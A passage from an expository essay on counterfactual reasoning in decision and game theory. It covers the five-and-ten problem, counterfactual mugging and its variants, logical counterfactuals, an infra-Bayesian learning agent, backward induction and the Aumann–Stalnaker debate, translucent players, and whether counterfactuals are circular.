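The LessWrong user who described the clever professor and his tyres makes a simpler suggestion, that the agent should ask what would happen to a different program that returns 10 here and otherwise behaves the same, instead of asking what follows if its own program returns 10. This different program is close to A′ from the discussion of Taylor's proposal, but the suggestion specifies exactly how to build it.

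The recipe is an operator called CounterfactuallyDoing, which takes an agent, a situation and a choice. It returns a new agent that

- makes the given choice in the given situation
- does what the old agent would do in any other situation, except that wherever the old agent's code refers to itself, it now refers to the new agent

The world U becomes a function that takes an agent as its input, so the agent is now in much the same position as Alexei with his video game. It looks for proofs of

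U(CounterfactuallyDoing(Self, S, 5)) = x and U(CounterfactuallyDoing(Self, S, 10)) = y

where S is the choice between the bills. If it finds a proof with x > y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10, as before.

The first substituted agent always takes the $5 in S and the second always takes the $10, so x is 5 and y is 10. Suppose the agent could prove that x is 5 and y is 0. It would take the $5, but this wouldn't make y equal to 0, because y is the payoff of another program that takes the $10 regardless. The agent therefore can't show that if the claim is provable, it is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Supposing a different action is also consistent, because it doesn't require a fixed program to give an output it doesn't give.

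The operator also seems to help with the first version of Troll Bridge. A substituted agent that always crosses gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't. PA can't prove either payoff unless it proves something false about its own consistency. So the real agent remains unsure about the bridge, as Demski thinks it should. An agent that uses probabilities could then weigh the risk. A troll that punished special cases in an agent's code would still defeat it.

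In the proposal's second example, an agent makes two choices and gets a prize only if they match. The agent supposes a first choice and then has to predict the substituted agent's second choice, which involves another search for proofs. According to the post, any sensible search will work. This is less clear than for a single choice, because predicting that the second search will find nothing misleading requires knowing that the agent's logic is consistent, at least for proofs up to a certain length. The construction had not been run through a theorem prover, so even the simple case has no machine-checked proof.

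He or she also admits that the agent will sometimes fail to cooperate. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that can read its code and cooperates only when doing so is what secures the agent's cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program in this spirit, PrudentBot, which defects against a program that always cooperates. With the payoffs from the twin case, the agent compares two substitutes:

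- One always cooperates. The other program has no need to cooperate to secure this, so it defects, and the substitute gets nothing.
- One always defects. The other program defects as well, and the substitute gets $1,000.

The agent therefore defects and gets $1,000, when mutual cooperation would have paid $1,000,000. The other program responds to the agent's reasoning, which the agent has replaced with a fixed choice. The author accepts this loss and argues that an agent whose code other players can read isn't really making a live decision anyway. The operator depends on the assumption that there is no important difference between reliably making a choice and having committed to it in advance.

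One commenter agreed that the method solves the five-and-ten problem but said it amounts to CDT, since replacing the choice is basically a causal intervention. It might therefore fail on the problems that led people to choose by proof. The author replied that the method was only meant to make very simple decisions work for agents that reason about themselves, and that other decision theories could use the same operator.

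The comment is right that this is an intervention, but the advice depends on how someone writes U. As with A′, the new program might also replace the one Newcomb's predictor examines, so the agent takes only B, or the old prediction might stand, so it takes both. Someone has to decide in advance which parts of the world receive the new program, and choosing by proof was supposed to avoid that decision.

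## Supposing that the world, rather than the agent, had been different

We can suppose that a coin landed heads instead of tails without changing the agent's program. She still wants the same things and reasons in the same way, and only what she sees is different. Nothing she can deduce about herself contradicts the supposition. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem made its own conclusion true, but she can't change how a coin lands by proving something about it.

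In a structural model, the coin toss is usually a variable that nothing else in the model causes, so one can set it to "heads" and recalculate without deleting any causal links. The model also assigns each side a probability, which one can test by tossing the coin repeatedly. If the laws of physics are deterministic, heads would have required either a different past or a small violation of those laws, but the payoff rarely depends on which.

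The difficulty arises again when the outcome on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails, much as the contents of the transparent boxes depended on how she would respond to a full one. To say what would have happened on heads, we then need a fact about how she responds to an observation she makes only on tails.

### Paying after a lost toss

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest predictor called Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

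| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. After she sees tails, only the second column affects her winnings, so paying is worth −$100. Both figures are correct, and the dispute is about which one she should use to decide.

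Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega is right with probability r whatever her policy is, paying has the higher average payoff when 5,000(2r − 1) is more than 50, that is, when r is above 0.505.

An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem still gets a million dollars, whereas the agent who pays Omega gets nothing. Nor can she take comfort in the thought that some other version of her gets the money. Nesov stipulates in a postscript that the coin is deterministic, so even if quantum physics describes many branching worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them.

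According to LessWrong's wiki article *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Paying neither causes her to receive money nor gives her evidence that she will. Updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that looked best before any observation, recommends paying. The updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe would also recommend it, so the case for paying doesn't depend on logical counterfactuals.

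If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract requiring her to give a third party $1,000 if she refused to pay Omega. On tails, she would then have paid the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Hardly anyone objects to signing such a contract. Schwarz likewise says that in Newcomb's problem, someone who can commit to taking only box B before the prediction should do so. But he points out that committing turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree that she should have signed the contract if she had had the chance, and still keep her $100.

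One reader of Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that Omega appears a moment from now and says it would have given her $10,000 if she had been someone who pays. She would then wish she had been that sort of person, and that sort of person pays when asked. This is a good reason to want the disposition while the coin could still land heads. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, which the argument doesn't really answer.

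Another comment tried to give a more ordinary example. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets in a lottery, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But they will see Bob again and want future favours from him, and it isn't clear that Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Repetition changes the problem with Omega too. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky's view is that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly made such offers, and in that case CDT also seems to recommend paying.

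### Which starting point to choose from

Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and gives nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose an agent meets No-mega with probability p and plays Omega's game with probability 1 − p. On average, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

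One commenter asked why the agent in Nesov's story may use her knowledge that she has met Omega, which seems to justify setting p to zero, when she may not use her knowledge that the coin landed tails. If she ignores both facts, her choice depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet each predictor. If she uses both, she should refuse.

A defender of paying answered that the agent should act as her past self would have committed her to acting in this exact situation. The defender argued that her past self had no more reason to expect a No-mega than a predictor with the opposite policy, so the two roughly cancel out. That may be true of No-mega, but it depends on her earlier beliefs, which could have been different. An agent who chooses her policy before observing anything needs a probability for every situation she might meet, including some she has never thought of. If those probabilities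 are bad, learning this later won't let her improve the policy unless the policy already allowed for it.

### When paying wins either way

Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it independently thought of a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks her for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who would pay in both cases therefore benefits in the actual world, rather than only in an unrealised one.

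| On heads she | On tails she | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | pays | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pays | refuses | −$100 | $10,000 |
| refuses | pays | $10,000 | −$100 |
| refuses | refuses | $0 | $0 |

Whatever her policy for the other side, refusing on this side leaves her $100 better off, as defecting does in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But someone who reasons that way on both sides gets nothing, while someone who always pays gets $9,900.

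In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong uses the dilemma to challenge the principle that an agent should stop caring about a possibility once an observation has ruled it out. He quotes Garrabrant, who complains that, as far as he knows, every argument for maximising expected utility relies on this principle. Leong also changes the stakes. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Omega then explains the game and asks her for $1. After she decides, Omega opens the envelope and, if the prediction says she would have refused, does $1,000,000 worth of damage to her.

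A reader replied that he would refuse, because he could be punished only by way of another self who doesn't exist. Someone else pointed out that he had just told everyone what he would have done if the toss had gone the other way, so Omega would know it too and would punish him. This seems right, because the envelope is on the table and its contents will cost him $1,000,000, even though the other toss never happened.

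It is less clear that the example helps the case for paying in the original mugging. The agent here pays because her choice is a good guide to what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and so to what she will actually receive. Let c be the probability that she would have made the same choice either way. With the $100 and $10,000 payoffs, EDT recommends paying when c is above 0.505, even though she has updated on the coin. She can consistently pay here and refuse in the original mugging, because there she has no money to gain.

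Leong accepts that paying in his problem doesn't commit anyone to paying in Nesov's, but he still thinks it removes the main objection to paying, which was that unrealised outcomes are irrelevant. He also suggests charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent can't assume she would make the same choice on both and has to think about her whole policy. This probably changes little, since both prices are tiny compared with $10,000. CDT recommends refusing in all these cases. As another reader of Leong's post observed, supporters of CDT already know that they do badly against such predictors, and it's hard to see why one more case should change their minds.

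### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Nesov later replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even, and says that it would have paid $10,000 had the digit been odd, provided the agent would pay if it was even. An agent who doesn't know the digit might consider odd and even equally likely, in which case her policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could not have been odd, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have had a different sum.

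*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI can't calculate the digit but can write a program to play in its place, and the program will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. This is the same as choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that considers odd and even equally likely should take the bet. To be consistent with that choice, it seems the AI must keep paying even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

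A commenter on the same post objects that the problem isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit. When the digit is odd, Omega must work out whether she would have paid if it had been even *and she had verified this*, but her check would have shown that it was odd. If she doesn't check, Omega can tell her that the digit is even, and the question has an answer.

Omega could deal with checking in several ways, and they reward different policies. Suppose it uses a simulation of her, and compare an agent who always pays with one who pays only if she calculates that the digit is odd. The figures are averages for someone who begins with equal probabilities:

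| When the digit is odd, Omega | Always pay | Pay only on finding it odd |
|---|---|---|
| tells the simulation it is even and prevents any check | $4,950 | $0 |
| tells the simulation it is even but allows a check | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| alters the simulation so that its check gives "even" | $4,950 | $0 |

In the middle row, the agent who pays only on finding an odd digit never loses anything. If the digit is even, she refuses to pay. If it is odd, the simulation finds this and pays, so she gets the $10,000. Nesov prefers the method in the last row, which replaces the result of the calculation inside the agent's program.

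The change is easy to make if the program calculates the digit in one place and uses the result nowhere else. Making a program treat 1 as even would be much harder, because the program might rely on 1 being odd almost everywhere. Different edits would produce different behaviour, and the mathematics doesn't determine which edit is correct, so the supposition is well defined only once someone has specified how Omega makes the change.

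The problem disappears if Omega picks the position of the digit at random. The 10,000th digit of pi is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so "the digit might have been odd" can mean that Omega might have picked the next position, which doesn't require any digit of pi to change. The random choice of position works like a coin flip.

The digit is fixed, so the agent's 50% probability reflects only calculations the agent hasn't done yet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) distinguishes an agent that can't calculate the digit, which should agree to pay, from one that can. Many agents will be unable to calculate it at one time and able to at another. Such an agent could keep to its policy by never letting the calculation affect what it does, but it may need the same mathematics for something else. Choosing a policy "before observing" was already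 vague when the observation was a coin toss, and here the agent also has to decide how much arithmetic to treat as unknown.

### What an agent would do on other observations

Most formal work avoids some of these problems by treating an agent as a function A that assigns an action to every observation. The equation A(tails) = pay means that the agent pays on seeing tails, whether or not she ever sees it. Demski, in his exchange with Taylor about source code, argued that using this notation already means assuming facts about what the agent would have done.

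His example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has landed heads. The agent has nothing to decide and is waiting to hear whether she gets the $10,000, which depends on what Omega thinks she would have done on tails. If there is a fact about what she would have done, Omega's prediction can be right or wrong. A counterfactual nonrealist can say only that Omega calculated something and acted on it, and that there was no correct way to do the calculation.

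Demski compares three ways of writing down her behaviour on tails:

- The material conditional "if she sees tails, she pays" is automatically true when the coin lands heads, and so is "if she sees tails, she refuses".
- The conditional probability of paying given tails is undefined, on the usual definition, once she is certain of heads.
- A(tails) can still be either "pay" or "refuse".

Once the coin has landed heads, only the function can represent the difference between an agent who would have paid on tails and one who would have refused. So someone who uses the function accepts at least these counterfactuals, even if she rejects all the others. Taylor replied that when the observation comes from the senses, "A(tails) = pay" is a logical fact about the program and doesn't suppose anything impossible.

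An experimenter can't make a program give a different output for the same input, but she can run a copy on an input that the original never receives. She can infer from the copy's output what the agent would have done had the world been different, provided that the agent would then have received that input and run the program correctly. Those assumptions are usually safe for a computer, but nobody can list the inputs to a human being, let alone reset the person and change one of them.

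### Keeping the value of ruled-out outcomes

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does, and normally assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its policy.

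The agent's update rule bears directly on the mugging. An ordinary Bayesian agent discards the outcomes that an observation rules out. This agent adds their expected value to a running total, b:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μ gives the probabilities of complete histories, λ is a weight, L selects the histories that fit the observation, and g is the total reward. If an agent sees tails and has a policy of paying, the rule counts 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 from the tails outcome and 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from the total b. The policy is still worth $4,950, as it was before the toss, and refusing is still worth $0.

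Aryal and colleagues don't report a test on counterfactual mugging. They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts "one box" with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's expected reward is 10q + (1 − p). Raising p increases this reward when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, so taking one box is best when α is above 0.55 and taking both is best when it is below. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues say the same approach gives optimal behaviour in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to flee to a city where Death won't expect him.

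The Newcomb result doesn't show how an agent could discover that its rewards depend on its policy, or distinguish that case from one where the environment merely responds to its acts. The programmers gave the agent the complete table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that received the same formula and maximised over p would have chosen the same way, with or without a rule about worst cases.

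The worst-case rule does make a difference in their other experiments, where the rewards don't depend on the policy. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better arm sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a standard Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew how rare the risky worlds were.

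## What other players would do if one deviated

The other players in a game choose for themselves, so their response to an unexpected move depends on how they would interpret it, whereas Omega and Newcomb's predictor respond to an agent's policy by a rule stated in the problem. Stalnaker, one of the two philosophers behind the closest-world theory, also applied counterfactuals to games. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he notes that the reasoning can become quite complex when several people have to take account of each other's deliberation.

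### Working backwards from the last move

In the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal described in 1981, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. Suppose Ann and Bob play a version with three turns. Both see every move, and each cares only about their own winnings.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops on her first turn | $2 | $1 |
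| Bob stops on his turn | $1 | $4 |
| Ann stops on her second turn | $5 | $3 |
| Nobody stops | $4 | $6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. On her second turn, Ann would stop, because $5 is more than $4. Bob would get only $3 by continuing, so he would stop and take $4. That would leave Ann with $1 if she continued on her first turn, so she stops then and takes $2. Both would have received more if they had reached her second turn.

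Ann makes the only move, but she chooses it because of what Bob would do next, and he would do that because of what she would do after that. Game theorists therefore define a strategy as a plan for every turn a player might have, including turns that the plan itself prevents. Ann's strategy is to stop on both her first and second turns, even though stopping on the first prevents the second.

### What Bob would think if his turn came

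The players don't need to know much for this reasoning to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), in a three-turn game it is enough that Ann and Bob are rational, that Bob knows Ann is rational, and that Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is.

Now suppose Bob also knows everything that Ann knows. He can then work out that she will stop at once and that his turn will never come. If it does come, something he thought he knew must be false, and he may have relied on it when he planned to stop.

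Game theorists often go further and assume that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bicchieri (1988) notes in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* that this assumption had led to several paradoxes. The economist Philip Reny later argued that the assumption is consistent only in trivial games, where backward induction leads the players through every possible turn.

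In lecture slides about a similar game, Pacuit and Roy give two explanations that Bob could consider. Ann may not believe that he is both rational and right about what she will do next, or she may have made a mistake. In either case, rationality wasn't common knowledge.

Bob's choice can depend on which explanation he accepts. Let q be his probability that Ann would let the game continue on her second turn. Continuing is then worth 3 + 3q to him, so it beats stopping when q is above 1/3. If Bob decides that Ann is careless or generous, he might well continue, and Ann could then stop and collect $5. If she thought there was more than a one-in-four chance that Bob would continue, it was rational for her to continue on her first turn. But then her move wasn't a mistake, and Bob shouldn't have taken it as a sign that she makes mistakes.

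In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno retells a comic strip about this kind of inference. A father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because the bridge being on fire is more likely than all his level-headed friends going crazy at once.

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction on these grounds in 1987. He later wrote that most people now accepted his claim that rational players wouldn't necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. He added that the game theorist Robert Aumann had nevertheless formally defended the view that play will follow the backward-induction path.

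### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if rationality is common knowledge, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. The theorem has several conditions, some of which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out:

- The game is finite, and everyone sees every earlier move.
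- Backward induction gives a unique outcome, as it does when no player gets the same payoff at two different endings.
- Each player knows his or her own strategy.
- It is common knowledge that every player is rational at every turn, including turns that nobody reaches. A player is rational at a turn unless he or she knows that another strategy would pay more from there on.

The proof for Ann and Bob follows the earlier reasoning. Whatever Ann knows, stopping on her second turn pays her more than continuing, so her strategy must be to stop there. Bob knows this because he knows she is rational, so his strategy must be to stop. Ann knows Bob would stop, so she stops at once.

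This avoids the puzzle because Bob's plan is judged by what he knows before the game, including that he will never carry it out, so he never has to explain a surprising move. Aumann calls claims such as "if Bob's turn came, he would stop" substantive conditionals, which he says are neither material conditionals nor counterfactuals. They can't be material conditionals, because "if Bob's turn comes, he continues" would then also be true, since his turn never comes. The reason they aren't counterfactuals is less clear.

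Some later writers interpret the theorem as assuming that, at each turn, the players believe everyone will be rational from then on, whatever happened earlier. Bob can believe this about Ann after she makes one odd move, but it would be harder to believe after she had made twenty in a hundred-turn game.

A weaker assumption is enough in the centipede game. Aumann (1998) showed in *On the Centipede Game* that the first player stops at once if it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the turns they actually reach.

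### Stalnaker's reply

Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply backward induction if a surprise can change what the players believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which has the same order of turns as the centipede game. Ann and Bob each get $2 if Ann stops on her first turn, $1 if Bob stops, nothing if Ann stops on her second turn, and $3 if nobody stops. Here, by backward induction, both should continue every time.

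In the example, Ann stops at once because she knows that Bob would stop if his turn came, leaving her with only $1. Stopping would be rational for Bob, even though he now knows that Ann would continue on her second turn and that they would each get $3. If his turn came, he would see that she had given up $2 for what she expected to be $1, and he would no longer be sure that she would play sensibly on her second turn. If she didn't, he would get nothing, so he wouldn't know that continuing pays more.

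Stalnaker describes what would be true if a turn came with a selection function, like the one in the closest-world theory. The function has to meet three conditions:

1. The players reach that turn.
2. If they reach it anyway, nothing changes.
3. From that turn on, everyone's strategy is the same as before.

These conditions don't restrict what anyone would believe. In the example, Ann would still continue on her second turn, as planned, but Bob would no longer know that she would.

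This standard of rationality is lenient, since Bob can rationally stop as long as he isn't sure that continuing is better. If he had to maximise his expected payoff instead, he would stop only if he thought Ann was more than two-thirds likely to stop on her second turn. One strange move seems like weak evidence for so high a probability, although Stalnaker's conditions allow it.

### Where the two theorems part

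At a 1998 round table, Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of "substantive rationality" implies backward induction, and Stalnaker stated one that it doesn't. Halpern (2003) explains in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that both proofs are correct.

Players are substantively rational if, for every turn they could have, they would act rationally if they reached it. Halpern traces the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to how they interpret this counterfactual. Aumann judges whether a player's move would be rational by what the player knows at the start of the game, while Stalnaker judges it by what the player would know if their turn came.

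Halpern shows that Aumann's conclusion follows in Stalnaker's kind of model if we also assume that, when a player reaches a turn, he considers a way of playing the rest of the game possible only if he considered it possible at the start. Bob violates this assumption in the example. At the start, he rules out that Ann would stop on her second turn, but her first move makes him think she might.

The assumption is reasonable if Ann's first move was a slip of the finger, since a slip is no evidence of how she will play later. It is much less reasonable if people who make one bad decision tend to make others. Neither the rules of the game nor the claim that rationality is common knowledge determines which is true of Ann.

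### When the players move at the same time

If everyone moves at once, nobody sees a deviation in time to respond to it. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, and testing for one means considering a counterfactual in which one player's strategy changes and the others' stay fixed.

Bonanno uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain 1 by defecting if the other still cooperated.

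Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. If being rational only means choosing the best act given one's preferences and beliefs, her choice is rational. Anyone who disputes this has to find something wrong with her beliefs, but they satisfy the usual principles of belief revision, which require only coherence.

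The critic can add an independence condition, which requires the player to consider the same choices by the other player possible whichever act she supposes she does. Bonanno quotes the philosopher William Harper and Stalnaker, who both think this condition is already part of a simultaneous game, because neither player's choice can influence the other's. Others have defended the player's beliefs by pointing to the game's symmetry, or by supposing that the players are identical in some relevant way, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

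Even if we hold the other player fixed, we still have to say whether the deviating player's beliefs or her rationality changes. Suppose Ann wants to meet Bob and goes to the café because she expects him there. In the closest world where she goes to the park instead, either she still expects him at the café and is acting irrationally, or she is still rational and expects him in the park.

### Translucent players

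In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) drop the assumption that a player can change strategy without affecting what the others do. A "translucent" player may believe that others would detect a change of plan and respond to it.

In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings in a small reward, r, and a firm that gets sued pays a large penalty, p. Suing adds r whatever the other firm does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision might leak before the other firm acts.

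Suppose one firm expects the other to sue only if it learns that it is about to be sued, and the chance of a leak is ε. If suing brings in r and a leak leads to a penalty of p, suing is worth r − εp and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better when εp is greater than r. For example, if r is $10,000 and p is $1,000,000, holding back is better when the chance of a leak is more than 1%.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, also allow for doubt about whether the other player would cooperate in the first place. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b, which is larger than c. Consider someone who intends to cooperate. She thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β, but that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α and defect too. Her expected payoffs are

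- cooperating: βb − c
- defecting: (1 − α)βb

Cooperating is therefore rational when

αβb ≥ c

Bonanno's payoffs fit this formula with b = 2 and c = 1, if everyone also gets 1 whatever happens. So α times β has to be at least 1/2. If she is 90% confident that the other player will cooperate, her expected payoffs are as follows:

| Chance that he would notice | Chance that he cooperates if she defects | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
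|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 18% | 1.8 | 1.36 |

She should cooperate if he is more than about 56% likely to notice. If she thought he was less than 50% likely to cooperate anyway, she should defect however likely he was to notice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, b is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000, so α times β only has to reach 0.001.

CDT gives the same advice, because if her change of plan shows on her face and he reacts to it, her defecting causes him to defect. That can't happen when the twins are in separate rooms.

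The formula applies only to someone who already intends to cooperate. It doesn't explain how she came to intend that, and a player who intended to defect would need separate beliefs about what would happen if she switched.

Her beliefs also don't have to be true. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people get used to others sensing their plans in everyday life and carry this expectation into anonymous experiments on computers, where it is arguably inappropriate. They mention evidence that pictures of watching eyes lead people to give more and litter less, perhaps because the eyes make them feel more translucent. The formula also fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost is smaller. Many theories would predict that, but Capraro and Halpern argue that most other theories can't explain all the patterns they consider across four games.

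### Threats that nobody would carry out

It might seem that a translucent player could justify any act by imagining the right response to the alternatives. Halpern and Pass show that this isn't so. They use a closest-state function that gives, for each player and each strategy, the state that would result if the player switched to it. They then assume that everyone is rational, that everyone believes the others would still be rational even if he or she switched, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. What follows depends on the function:

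- If everyone else's strategies and beliefs stay the same when one player switches, the possible strategies are those that standard game theory calls rationalizable. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only defecting.
- If the function can be anything, a strategy is ruled out only when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. One then removes those strategies and repeats the test on what is left. In Bonanno's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can pay 2 and defecting can pay as little as 1, so both survive.

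The second test is weak, but in some games it is enough to determine what both players do. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever names the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 pays 1, and naming anything else pays at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 pays 2, and any higher number pays at least 2.5. Repeating this reasoning leaves only 10.

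The argument relies on what each player thinks the other would do after a switch. Suppose both name 2 and know that they both will, and each believes that if she named a higher number, the other would drop to 1. Switching would then get her 1.5 instead of 2, so it is rational for both to name 2. They can also have common belief that everyone is in fact rational. But no rational player would respond by dropping to 1, so each must believe that the other would stop being rational if she switched.

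Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about a closely related question. A belief that the other player is rational can hold in the actual situation but fail in the one that a deviation would lead to, and the solution of the game may depend on whether it fails there.

### What the rules of a game settle

A game's rules determine the payoff for every combination of moves, including those that nobody will play, and what each player would see. In the centipede game, the rules imply that Ann would get $1 if she continued and Bob then stopped. They don't determine whether Bob would stop if she continued, because that depends on what he would believe about her.

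In a simultaneous game, the answer depends on whether the rules include the independence of the players' choices. If they do, as Harper and Stalnaker think, then a player who expects the other to cooperate must also expect him to cooperate if she defects. The two firms, whose choices can leak, would then be playing a different game, in which leaks and responses to them are moves. Halpern and Pass considered modeling this larger game but decided against it. The modeler would have to specify how likely each leak is, and strategies would have to cover endless sequences of leaks and reactions. It would also be unclear what it means to intend an act that one may revise at any moment.

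In another paper, Bonanno characterises the outcomes of both backward induction and Nash equilibrium without counterfactuals or belief revision, relying on a very weak notion of rationality called material rationality. The result is useful for predicting where play will end, but Ann may still want to know what Bob would do if she continued.

To get some evidence about how Bob would respond if Ann deviated, an experimenter could hire people to play Ann's part and continue on the first turn, then record what the Bobs do. The Bobs must not know about the arrangement, because they couldn't infer anything about how Ann reasons from a move she was paid to make.

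## Are counterfactuals circular?

To work out what Bob would do if Ann continued, we have to decide what her move would leave unchanged. But that is also a question about what would happen if she continued, so the explanation seems circular.

People who call counterfactuals circular may mean different things. Some may mean that philosophers define causes by counterfactuals and counterfactuals by causes. Others may mean that an agent chooses an act because of what she believes will follow if she chooses it, or that nobody can justify a way of forming counterfactuals without already using some. Answering one of these complaints often doesn't answer the others.

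### Defining causes and counterfactuals by each other

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea of such theories is that conditionals like "if A had not occurred, C would not have occurred" can explain what causal claims mean. Because Lewis's theory, the best known of these, explains causation this way, his ranking of possible worlds couldn't mention causes without being circular.

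In *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, Schaffer (2004) argues that the ranking has to rely partly on causation. In one example, from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, Lucky bets on heads while a coin is in the air. The coin lands tails by pure chance, and Lucky loses. It seems true that if he had bet on tails, he would have won.

In one world where Lucky bets on tails, the coin still lands tails and he wins. In another, it lands heads and he loses again. Both worlds need the same small miracle to change his bet, and each preserves one fact about the actual world, either how the coin landed or that Lucky lost. Lewis's ranking makes them equally close, so it implies only that Lucky might have won.

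Schaffer proposes counting a match with the actual world only in matters that the supposition doesn't causally affect. The bet affects whether Lucky loses but not how the coin lands, so only a match in how it lands counts, and he would have won. If we suppose instead that Lucky had swatted the coin in mid-air, we think only that he might have won, which suggests that people pay attention to what causes what.

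Schaffer's rule also handles an example from Ryan Wasserman. A beetle is in a sealed box with a button wired to a nuclear bomb. It never touches the button, and soon afterwards the box vanishes without trace. If the beetle had pressed the button, the bomb would surely have gone off. But Lewis's ranking favours a world where a small miracle stops the signal in the wire, because the box then vanishes with all the evidence and the future matches ours perfectly. Under Schaffer's rule, that match doesn't count, because the future depends on whether the beetle presses the button.

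The reasoning is circular if "Lucky's bet affects the coin" means that the coin would have landed differently had he bet differently. We would then need to know how the coin would have landed before we could work out how it would have landed.

Schaffer thinks this is harmless. Facts about causes and facts about counterfactuals can both depend on how events are arranged in the world. What we lose is the hope of defining one idea completely before starting on the other, and he doubts that concepts have definitions of that kind anyway. This seems right for Lucky, since nearly everyone would agree that his bet doesn't affect the coin. (Schaffer admits that the sound of his voice would in fact disturb it slightly, and that our confidence fades once we remember this.)

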